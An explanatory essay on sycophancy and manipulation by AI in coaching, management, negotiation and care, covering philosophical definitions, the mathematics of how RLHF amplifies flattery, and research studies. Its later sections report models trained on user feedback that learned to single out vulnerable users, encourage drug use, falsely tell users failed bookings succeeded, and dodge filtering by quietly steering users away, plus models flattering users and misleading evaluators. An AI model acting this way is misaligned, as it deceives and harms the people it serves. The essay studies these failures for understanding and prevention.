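# AI in Coaching, Management, Negotiation and Care: The Risks of Sycophancy and Manipulation

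## Relational work, and what counts as rapport, flattery and manipulation

Relational work, such as coaching, managing, negotiating or caring, is work whose result depends on the relationship between the worker and the person served. A coach can do little for a client who hides what is going wrong, and a patient who distrusts the nurse is less likely to take the pills. Until recently only people did such work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, individuals and companies have handed some of it to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject in almost any tone.

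Relational work depends on rapport, which means a person feels understood and at ease with whoever they are dealing with. Agreement and praise can build rapport quickly, but they can also leave the person worse informed or steer them towards a choice they would have refused if they had seen what was happening.

### Emotional labour and connective labour

Sociologists were studying the commercial use of rapport long before chatbots. In *The Managed Heart*, Arlie Russell Hochschild (1983) describes sitting in on classes at the Delta Airlines training centre around 1980, where a pilot told trainee flight attendants to go out there and really smile. She compared the trainee beside her with a seven-year-old in a nineteenth-century wallpaper factory, a case Karl Marx had written about. The child helped make rolls of wallpaper, which can be counted, while the flight attendant's product is the passenger's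 state of mind, and the manner of the service is part of what the airline sells. Hochschild defines emotional labour as inducing or suppressing one's own feelings, for a wage, to keep up an outward manner that produces the right state of mind in someone else. The manner need not be pleasant, as with the bill collectors she also studied, whose job, according to the University of California Press summary of the book, is to be "nastier than natural".

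Hochschild worried mostly about the effect on workers, such as the flight attendant who comes off a long flight unable to switch off her cheerfulness and no longer sure which feelings are her own. That worry does not obviously apply to a language model, but another observation in the book does. When airlines sped up the job in the 1970s, attendants responded with a slowdown and offered less warmth. Producing warmth tires people, which limits how much of it an employer can extract. Software does not tire, so using it removes that limit.

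Allison Pugh, also a sociologist, defined connective labour in UVA Today's *Q&A* as the work of seeing another person, and having that person feel seen, as part of creating value. Parents, for example, pay for a child to learn algebra, not for the connection through which the child learns it. In *An Inequality Of Being Seen*, Pugh counts coaches, therapists, teachers, business managers and high-end sales staff among those who do this work. She interviewed more than 100 people over five years, and practitioners told her that the work succeeds more through witnessing, or reflecting the other person back to themselves, than through affection or even trust. If they are right, rapport does not require agreement, and a client can feel understood by a coach who has just told her she is wrong.

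Pugh doubts that machines can replace connective labour without loss, because part of the dignity of being seen is that the other person could have judged you and did not. Engineers answer that fear of judgement makes people hide things, and that people are more honest with a computer. *The Irreducible Link* (Thomé, 2025), a review of Pugh's book *The Last Human Job*, criticises the book for mentioning only in passing that connective labour can also serve politics or sales. For AI, this criticism matters more than the argument about dignity, because skill at making people feel seen is useful to whoever controls it, whatever their purpose.

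### How much of this work AI now does

The firmest numbers concern care and come from surveys of personal use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that one in ten of 5,119 US adults use chatbots for emotional support. Fewer, 4%, use them for companionship, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Among American teenagers, 12% use AI for emotional support or advice, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). These numbers vary considerably with the wording of the question. In SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, conducted in almost the same weeks as Pew's survey, 16% of 1,343 adults said they had used AI for mental health information or advice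 in the past year.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, the user wanted to know what they personally should do. *People are asking AI models for life advice*, from the University of Michigan, lists the main subjects as health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%), so roughly 10,000 conversations in the sample were effectively career coaching. An earlier Anthropic study found that people who came for interpersonal advice were often at a turning point, such as a career move. That study classed only 2.9% of conversations as emotional support or personal advice, as Iyer (2025) reported in *People use AI for companionship much less than we’re led to think*. The two studies defined their categories differently,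 so the figures do not show that such conversations doubled.

Therapy and companionship do not appear to be the most common use of AI, although *The rise of 'social offloading'* (Munis, 2026) repeats an often-heard Harvard Business Review finding that they are. In Pew's data, more than half of adults under 50 use chatbots to search for information, five times the share of all adults who use them for support. Claude's logs do not fit the finding either, though they may understate companionship, since people who want a companion can go to products designed for that.

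All these figures count people who choose to open a chatbot. They leave out employers that put an AI between themselves and their staff, and firms whose software negotiates with suppliers. Pew does report that 41% of employed adults under 30 use chatbots for tasks at work, but those tasks could be anything from writing a performance review to fixing a spreadsheet formula. On management, Munis offers anecdotes. In one, an employee suspected that AI had written her boss's message and asked an AI to interpret it. When it offered to draft a reply, she concluded that his AI was talking to hers. The story should be treated with some caution because it comes from Leena Rinne of Skillsoft, which sells an AI tool for rehearsing difficult conversations. But companies have been cutting middle managers, whose work still has to be done by other people or by software. Meta has an AI team with one boss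 for every 50 engineers, when the usual maximum is 25. Software was already doing a little of this work before chatbots. *Online Manipulation* (2019) mentions that the ride-hailing company Uber explored ways to influence its drivers' behaviour as well as its customers'.

### Who pays, who talks and who should benefit

An AI's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its counterpart is a person or agent it deals with who is not its principal. The four roles differ sharply in whether the AI deals with its principal or with a counterpart.

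| Role | Who usually pays | Who talks to the AI | Whose interests it should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | The client, or the client's employer | The client | The client's |
| Manager | The employer | The worker | The employer's, within the limits of what it owes the worker |
| Negotiator | The party it bargains for | That party for instructions, then the other side | Those of the party it bargains for |
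| Carer | The patient, a relative, an insurer or a care home | The patient | The patient's |

An AI coach's client is usually its principal, the party it acts for, so flattery harms the person the coach is there to help. A managed worker or a bargaining opponent is a counterpart, and flattering them may serve the principal well, which makes it a different problem, closer to manipulation. A negotiating AI that agrees with whoever is speaking to it would harm its principal by giving away the principal's money.

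Payment complicates these relationships because whoever pays may want something different from the person being helped. If an employer buys coaching for its staff and a client confides that she is thinking of leaving, the coach has obligations to both. A relative who pays for an AI carer may want a quiet evening even if the patient doesn't need one. The company that runs the AI nearly always has an interest too. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls such relationships layered, because the provider shapes what looks to the user like a conversation between two. A provider may earn more from higher engagement, measured in messages, minutes or return visits, whereas a good coach hopes that the client will eventually stop coming. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) uses the term in its title for designs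 that resolve this conflict in the provider's favour by exploiting the human urge to build and look after relationships, so that users act against their own interests.

Earp and colleagues argue more broadly that proper conduct depends on the role. In their example, a lonely, depressed person confides in a chatbot, which replies that it cannot discuss personal matters and that other resources exist. This reply would be a serious failure from a mental health app but might be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor. Whether friendliness and encouragement are appropriate also depends on the role, so one cannot tell from an AI's words alone whether it has flattered or manipulated someone.

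### Warmth and sycophancy

Warmth is a friendly, empathetic manner of speaking. A reply can be warm with or without agreeing, and "That sounds exhausting, and I think your sister has a point" is warm even though it supports the other person's side. Warmth is also distinct from the working alliance, which is the bond between client and coach or therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers on coaching and therapy measure the alliance by questionnaire.

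Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a person more than the facts or their interests warrant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user asserts, whether that is a fact, a judgement or a feeling. The paper distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, which is the production of claims with no basis in reality. Every statement in a sycophantic reply can be true and the reply can still mislead, for example by praising two good features of a plan and omitting that it will lose money.

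The form of sycophancy that matters most in relational work is social sycophancy, which is unwarranted affirmation of a person's actions, perspective or self-image rather than agreement with a factual claim. If a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, anyone can check. No reference book can settle whether someone behaved well in a quarrel, and a model that tells him he did has heard only his side. Du and colleagues explain the pattern with the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people try to maintain in company. An AI can overprotect face by endorsing a person's choices or by withholding correction or advice that they need. Human flattery often has onlookers who may show their doubt, but flattery from an AI usually happens in private.

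Du and colleagues also distinguish empathy, which aims at understanding, from sycophancy, which aims at the speaker's own advantage. This distinction works for courtiers but not for language models, which Du and colleagues themselves say have no self-interest in the ordinary sense. To tell whether a model is being empathetic or sycophantic, one has to compare what it told the person with the facts and with what would have been good for the person to hear.

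### What makes influence manipulative

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, and most of it is harmless. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement, for example through concealment, guilt or pressure. Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of definitions like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in a version from March 2026, begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing but she intends to do another. After reasoning with her fails, he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk. People commonly call each of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

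Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason makes the category either too narrow or too broad. If bypassing reason means involving no deliberation at all, as subliminal advertising is popularly believed to do, then nothing Irving does is manipulation, because Tonya is still thinking while he nags. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition covers graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to a job interview.

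*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more narrowly, as intentionally influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide, in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Rational persuasion, which offers reasons to weigh, and coercion, which removes the other options, are different because the person usually knows they are happening. Deception is one kind of manipulation among several. Guilt trips are hard to fit into this definition because their targets often recognize them. Susser and colleagues suspect that the guilt-tripper is trying to be covert and failing. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is a strained description of the teenager in the encyclopedia's example, who nags for a new phone and hides nothing.

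On trickery accounts, the fault in manipulation lies in what the target ends up believing or feeling. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's early version, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation and attention should go to what matters for the choice, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short of these standards. This explains Iago's manipulation of Othello, the guilt trip, which makes the target feel more guilt than the facts call for, and flattery, which inflates a person's view of themselves. It explains nagging and emotional blackmail poorly. Tonya may have no false beliefs, since Irving really will sulk.

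Those are the cases that accounts of manipulation as pressure handle best. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it plain that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it anyway, for the sake of the relationship. The physician has not lied or made a threat strong enough to count as coercion. On this view, manipulation lies between giving reasons and using force. Few of the view's defenders think all manipulation is pressure, though, so several philosophers say that it is either trickery or pressure. That matches how people talk but doesn't explain why one word should cover both, and Shlomo Cohen, among others, concludes that no strict definition is available and that manipulation shades gradually into ordinary influence.

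The most useful test for judging AI in relational work, though untidy, counts influence as manipulation if it involves either concealment or pressure. Testing only for concealment would miss a companion chatbot that openly begs a lonely user not to log off, and testing only for pressure would miss one that calmly lies.

### Four cases

Suppose a client, who is the principal here, tells a coach that she plans to leave a salaried job and open a café on six months' savings, and the coach answers that she is brave and should trust her instincts. If the savings would not last until the café broke even, the answer is social sycophancy, because it affirms her action and her picture of herself. A warm coach could have admired her ambition and then asked about the rent. Whether the answer is also manipulation depends on why the coach gave it. A coach who sincerely shares her optimism is coaching her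 poorly but not manipulating her. One who privately expects the café to fail, and encourages her because contented clients renew, is manipulating her on both the trickery and the hidden-influence accounts. Confidence can help a person carry out a hard plan, which is a reason to encourage her effort but does not justify misstating the odds.

A manager praises a warehouse worker's dedication on Thursday and on Friday asks him to work the weekend. The worker is a counterpart, and the employer is the principal and gains from the overtime. If the praise is true and the manager says openly that the site is short of people, this is persuasion. If the manager exaggerates the praise so that refusing will feel like failing to live up to it, this is trickery. If the worker can see through the praise but fears losing shifts, this is pressure, much like the case of the physician and the drug. The flattery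 pleases the worker but serves the employer, so sycophancy is the wrong main heading, even though the words might match the café coach's exactly.

Friendliness in a negotiation is easier to excuse. An AI buying for a retailer might chat pleasantly with a supplier and then ask for 4% off. Charm is on Irving's list of tactics, but the supplier knows that the buyer wants a lower price, and each side expects the other to be agreeable for a purpose. The encyclopedia describes a view on which manipulation is presumptively wrong, but the presumption lapses in some settings, as it does for a feint in sport. Patricia Greenspan similarly suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and bargaining has looser terms than care. The AI would still violate those terms if it invented a rival offer, let the supplier think it was a neutral broker, or drew out her money troubles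 in friendly talk in order to use them against her.

In the hardest case, a woman with dementia asks her carer when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. The carer says he will be along later, and she settles. The carer has agreed with her more than the facts warrant, but this may be just what her interests warrant, so the reply may meet only one half of the definition of sycophancy. It is also deception, which Susser and colleagues count as manipulation, although they allow that a greater benefit can justify manipulation. In the encyclopedia's example of manipulation for the target's own good, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but wavers, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many would judge that he acted rightly on balance but that an honest method would have been better. By that reasoning, the carer should first try something short of a lie,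 such as asking the woman what her husband is like. The comparison is imperfect, because Tonya can still weigh reasons, while the woman with dementia may be unable to, or may hear of the death as fresh news each time. It also matters who gains from the lie, since a care home has its own reasons to prefer calm residents.

### Intention, and how a model gets its manner

The verdict on the coach depended partly on motive, but a language model's motives are obscure, if it has any. The encyclopedia discusses an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever raises some target, such as engagement. It could settle on influences that everyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Whether the algorithm manipulates then depends on whether manipulation requires intent. Michael Klenk offers a more workable definition, that manipulating people means influencing them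 without caring whether the method shows them any reasons to do what one wants. A related proposal blames designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. Both direct attention to how developers built and trained the system, which outsiders can examine. Du and colleagues likewise attribute AI sycophancy to training data, training objectives and design choices.

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. Its developers show it passages and adjust its internal numbers each time to make the actual next word a little more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but its replies in conversation are erratic, so developers train it further, usually on examples of good replies. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers to the same question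 and mark the one they prefer. The developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer and express the prediction as a score. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model can learn to flatter without anyone telling it to, because a rater's mark records only which answer the rater preferred, not whether they liked it for being right or for being agreeable.

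## How training for approval or warmth produces flattery

If people rate agreeable answers a little higher than candid ones of similar quality, the reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and the language model ends up agreeing far more often than one would expect from the ratings alone. This amplification is mostly a mathematical effect, but the evidence that people prefer agreeable answers in this way is mixed.

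### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Reward models commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. It gives each answer a score, or reward $r$, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

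If the rewards are equal, raters split evenly. If $a$'s reward is higher by 0.3, raters prefer it 57% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, they prefer it 95% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The restraint matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from, and a language model that is free to chase the score can find strange answers that score well and read badly. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability for each answer and $\pi$ the trained model's, training looks for the $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

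$$\text{average reward under } \pi \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Shifting a little probability towards an answer $y$ gains its reward $r_y$ and costs $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum no shift can help, so the gain minus the cost must be equal for all answers, which gives

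$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r_y/\beta}$$

In other words, training multiplies the starting odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$.

Suppose the starting model, when advising the client who wants to open a café on six months' savings, calls her brave half the time and asks about the rent the other half. Suppose also that the flattering answer earns 0.3 more reward, so raters prefer it 57% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the even odds by $e^3$, or about 20, and the trained model gives the flattering answer about 95% of the time. Raters preferred the candid answer in 43% of comparisons, but the model now gives it only about 5% of the time.

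Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Flattering answers before training | Reward lead of flattery | $\beta$ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 1 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 69% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 50% | −0.3 | 0.1 | 5% |

At $\beta = 1$ the trained model reproduces the raters' split, so the exaggeration comes from the weak penalty. Developers have a good reason to keep the penalty weak, since the same multiplication turns a slight preference for clear and accurate answers into a model that reliably gives them. A model that almost never flatters before training still seldom does so afterwards. If raters lean towards candour by the same 0.3, training nearly eliminates flattery.

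Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty strength. Comparing average rewards reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few flattering answers with exceptionally high rewards can pull the model towards flattery even if candid answers score better on average. A shift towards flattery isn't guaranteed even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for candid answers can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. The proofs assume unlimited rating data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has neither, so the 95% in the café example is only a rough indication of scale.

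### What raters reward

The finding that human ratings reward agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it and more harshly if the user claimed to dislike it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

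All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause there. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful answer, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model then used these features to predict people's choices. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also tended to prefer the more truthful answer. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, which in the Bradley–Terry formula is a reward lead of roughly 0.24, a little less than in the café example.

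Optimising for such preferences had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, repeated mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

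In a further experiment directly relevant to coaching and care, Sharma and colleagues wrote out 266 misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer endorsing each one with answers that corrected it. The Claude 2 reward model scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher than the endorsement if the correction explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Part of the model's apparent bias towards flattery may therefore be a bias against curt answers.

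Researchers at Meta have since rechecked the ratings to see whether the user deserved the agreement, which the original analysis did not do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far answers in three datasets validated the user and, separately, whether the user's claim was sound. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more validating answer minus the share in which they chose the less validating one.

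| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, people chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right and deserved validation. This weakens the explanation that people simply like flattery and train models to produce it. But a reward model trained mainly on deserved agreement could still learn to reward agreement in general.

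The last column matters most for relational work. Coaches and counselling chatbots often hear claims such as "I was right to stop speaking to my sister", and when claims of that kind were unsound, Chatbot Arena's users favoured validation by a wide margin. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings are most biased when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, since people favour answers that match what they already believe. The Chatbot Arena results fit that conjecture and the HH-RLHF results fit it poorly, but the datasets differ in so many other ways that neither result is a strong test.

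Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined ratings without training a model on them. Shapira and colleagues studied the next step by testing public reward models on factual questions in which the user holds a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. When a reward model chose the best of several answers, giving it more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others, as the formula predicts. Optimisation therefore made the answers more truthful on most questions, but a model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

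### When engagement takes the place of ratings

A company may care less about ratings than about whether people come back. If the reward is the predicted chance that a user sends another message or renews a subscription, a small advantage for flattery in keeping users still leads the model to flatter in a large share of its replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) concludes that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. A team that tests two versions of an AI coach and keeps the one with better retention may select for flattery without meaning to.

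However, flattery may lose customers who want results. A café owner who went bankrupt because of her coach's encouragement is unlikely to renew, and she may warn her friends. Companies also have reputations to protect, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after it proved too flattering. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found that customising the model to flatter them less made it less intelligent, and who stopped using AI for emotional matters. Many users in that study thought sycophancy was designed to keep them engaged, much like the features of social networks. If candour retains customers better than flattery, the reward lead in the formula is negative, and optimising for retention makes the model more candid.

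The strength of the objection depends on how soon the customer can see the result. A retailer whose negotiating AI gives away 4% on every contract will see the loss in its accounts, so a vendor whose AI flatters the other side is likely to lose the retailer's business. A coaching client may wait a year to learn whether the advice was good, and even then she cannot tell what would have happened otherwise. A patient may never find out. A worker under an AI manager is not the customer and cannot cancel the subscription. The signals that companies collect most easily, such as a thumbs-up or another message, arrive within minutes. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that optimising for such short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests and undermine their trust.

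*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) points out that market pressure can come from what AI companies supply or from what users demand. Trials lasting several weeks have begun to show whether users prefer flattering AI once they have used it for a while.

Developers have tried training models on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict whether a user would give a reply a "Love" reaction. The developers combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness as judged by expert annotators and one for safety, so that they weren't optimizing for "Love" reactions alone.

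*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes efforts to improve conversational models already in public use. Its developers built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with their ordinary reward model, but the developers judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained on those signals would learn to flatter. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the concrete answers that came later, which taught the predictor to prefer wordy answers over clarifying questions. This bias is a problem for coaching, where asking a question may be the most useful response.

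The developers kept the signals as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. This reduces the pressure towards flattery but does not remove it, because choosing the best-scoring answer is also optimisation, as the experiment by Shapira and colleagues shows.

### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test what might happen if a developer trained a model directly on thumbs-up signals. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, and the researchers trained it towards the replies that got favourable reactions. They then repeated the process with the new version.

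The study used four settings. In the first, users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to return to drugs, and rewarded it for supporting what they wanted to do. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

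Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Two of the chatbots were sycophantic. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and the political one agreed with users however extreme their views. The other two settings produced manipulation in the full sense, because the model concealed information to influence users. In one, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of travelling. In the other, it left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice when users were undecided, and more of them went ahead with it.

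At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Some were exploitable, meaning that they rewarded harmful validation, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, these descriptions presented the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint. This kind of personalisation gets more reward than treating everyone alike, because the two groups reward different responses.

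Average scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hide such behaviour. The retrained models often scored no worse than the original, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the difference vanished. Two countermeasures also fell short. When another model screened out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in Google's Gemma-2 models, which were up to three times the size of the original model.

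Simulated users can show that training will find and exploit a weakness if it is there, but not how common the weakness is, because the researchers created it by instructing a language model to play someone who rewards bad advice. Nor can they show whether real vulnerable people would reveal themselves so clearly in conversation, or whether they would complain, consult a friend or leave. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic, and say that testing on real people would be costly and ethically difficult. They argue that a small minority of exploitable users is enough, which is plausible but remains an assumption about people. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators on lower-stakes tasks. Paid evaluators should be harder to single out than users, since a model normally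 has no information about the person who will mark its answer.

Later work with real users has confirmed part of this. *CharacterFlywheel* found that thumbs-up signals are biased towards flattery, though it did not report a model targeting vulnerable users. The nearest later evidence on targeting comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before a message inviting unwarranted agreement. When the description matched the person supposedly writing, unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference. These users were synthetic as well, and nobody had trained the models to exploit them. Still, an AI coach or carer that remembers its clients will often have this kind of description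 available.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound warmer can produce flattery even if developers never collect approval ratings. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) reports that five models all made more mistakes after being retrained to sound warmer.

The researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies as a close, supportive friend would, instructing it not to change the facts. They then trained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies. This method, supervised fine-tuning, uses neither raters nor a reward model. To check that the training had made the models warmer, the researchers measured how much more likely the new replies were to follow words like "My friend said"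 than "The stranger said". Human judges also found the retrained models warmer.

The researchers then tested the original and warm models on 500 questions each about general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warm training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. When a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, one original model said they were, but its warm version stressed that there were "lots of differing opinions", according to the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

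Across all tasks, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. People who seek comfort or coaching are often upset or have misread their situation, so warmth training adds the most errors when they most need an accurate answer.

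The article's summary gives a larger range, with error rates rising by 10 to 30 points. The detailed tables in an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), show how this fits with an average of about 7, breaking the results down by model, by the emotional or social context of the message and by whether the user stated a false belief. The increases range from 0.3 points, for Llama-8B on plain questions, to 27.5, for Qwen-32B with a sad user who holds a false belief. About a third exceed 10 points, and nearly all of those are for Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, the increases run from about 2 to 8 points. The average of 7.43 covers plain questions, with no emotion or false belief added, so it is a better guide to the typical effect than the headline range, which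 describes the bad cases.

The press release adds to the confusion with the phrase "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is too low as a relative increase. Errors rose by about 60% relative to each task's starting rate, because those rates were often small.

Several checks suggest that warm training did not simply damage the models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but errors still rose by 7 points after allowing for length. The strongest evidence comes from versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and free of emotion. These cold models ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13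 points fewer, and they were consistently more accurate than the warm ones.

Simply instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the earlier version's tables, Qwen-32B lost about 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief, while Llama-70B became about 4 points more accurate on plain questions. A company that changes only its chatbot's instructions may therefore lose less accuracy, or none, depending on the model.

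Warmth alone may not have caused all of the loss. The instructions for rewriting the replies were to validate the user's feelings as well as use friendly language, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Cold training also made Llama-70B noticeably better than it had been, so it was not a neutral comparison. The natural control would be a model trained on the same replies with their tone unchanged.

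*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) challenges the result on these grounds. Using controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the decline to distribution shift, meaning that the replies in the shared ChatGPT conversations differed from what the models had previously learned to write, and imitating them did harm whatever their tone. This explanation doesn't fit well with the results for the cold models, which were trained on the same conversations and declined little or not at all. Their blunt style may have offset the damage. The decline caused by warmth itself is then probably smaller than 7 points for models like these, but unlikely to be zero. The five models date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

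The challenge does not show that warmth is entirely harmless. In the same paper, models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at being honest about beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw something similar when an AI judge replaced human raters. They asked Claude Opus to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and marked down those that challenged them. A small Llama model trained on 20 sets of such instructions, one at a time, agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points.

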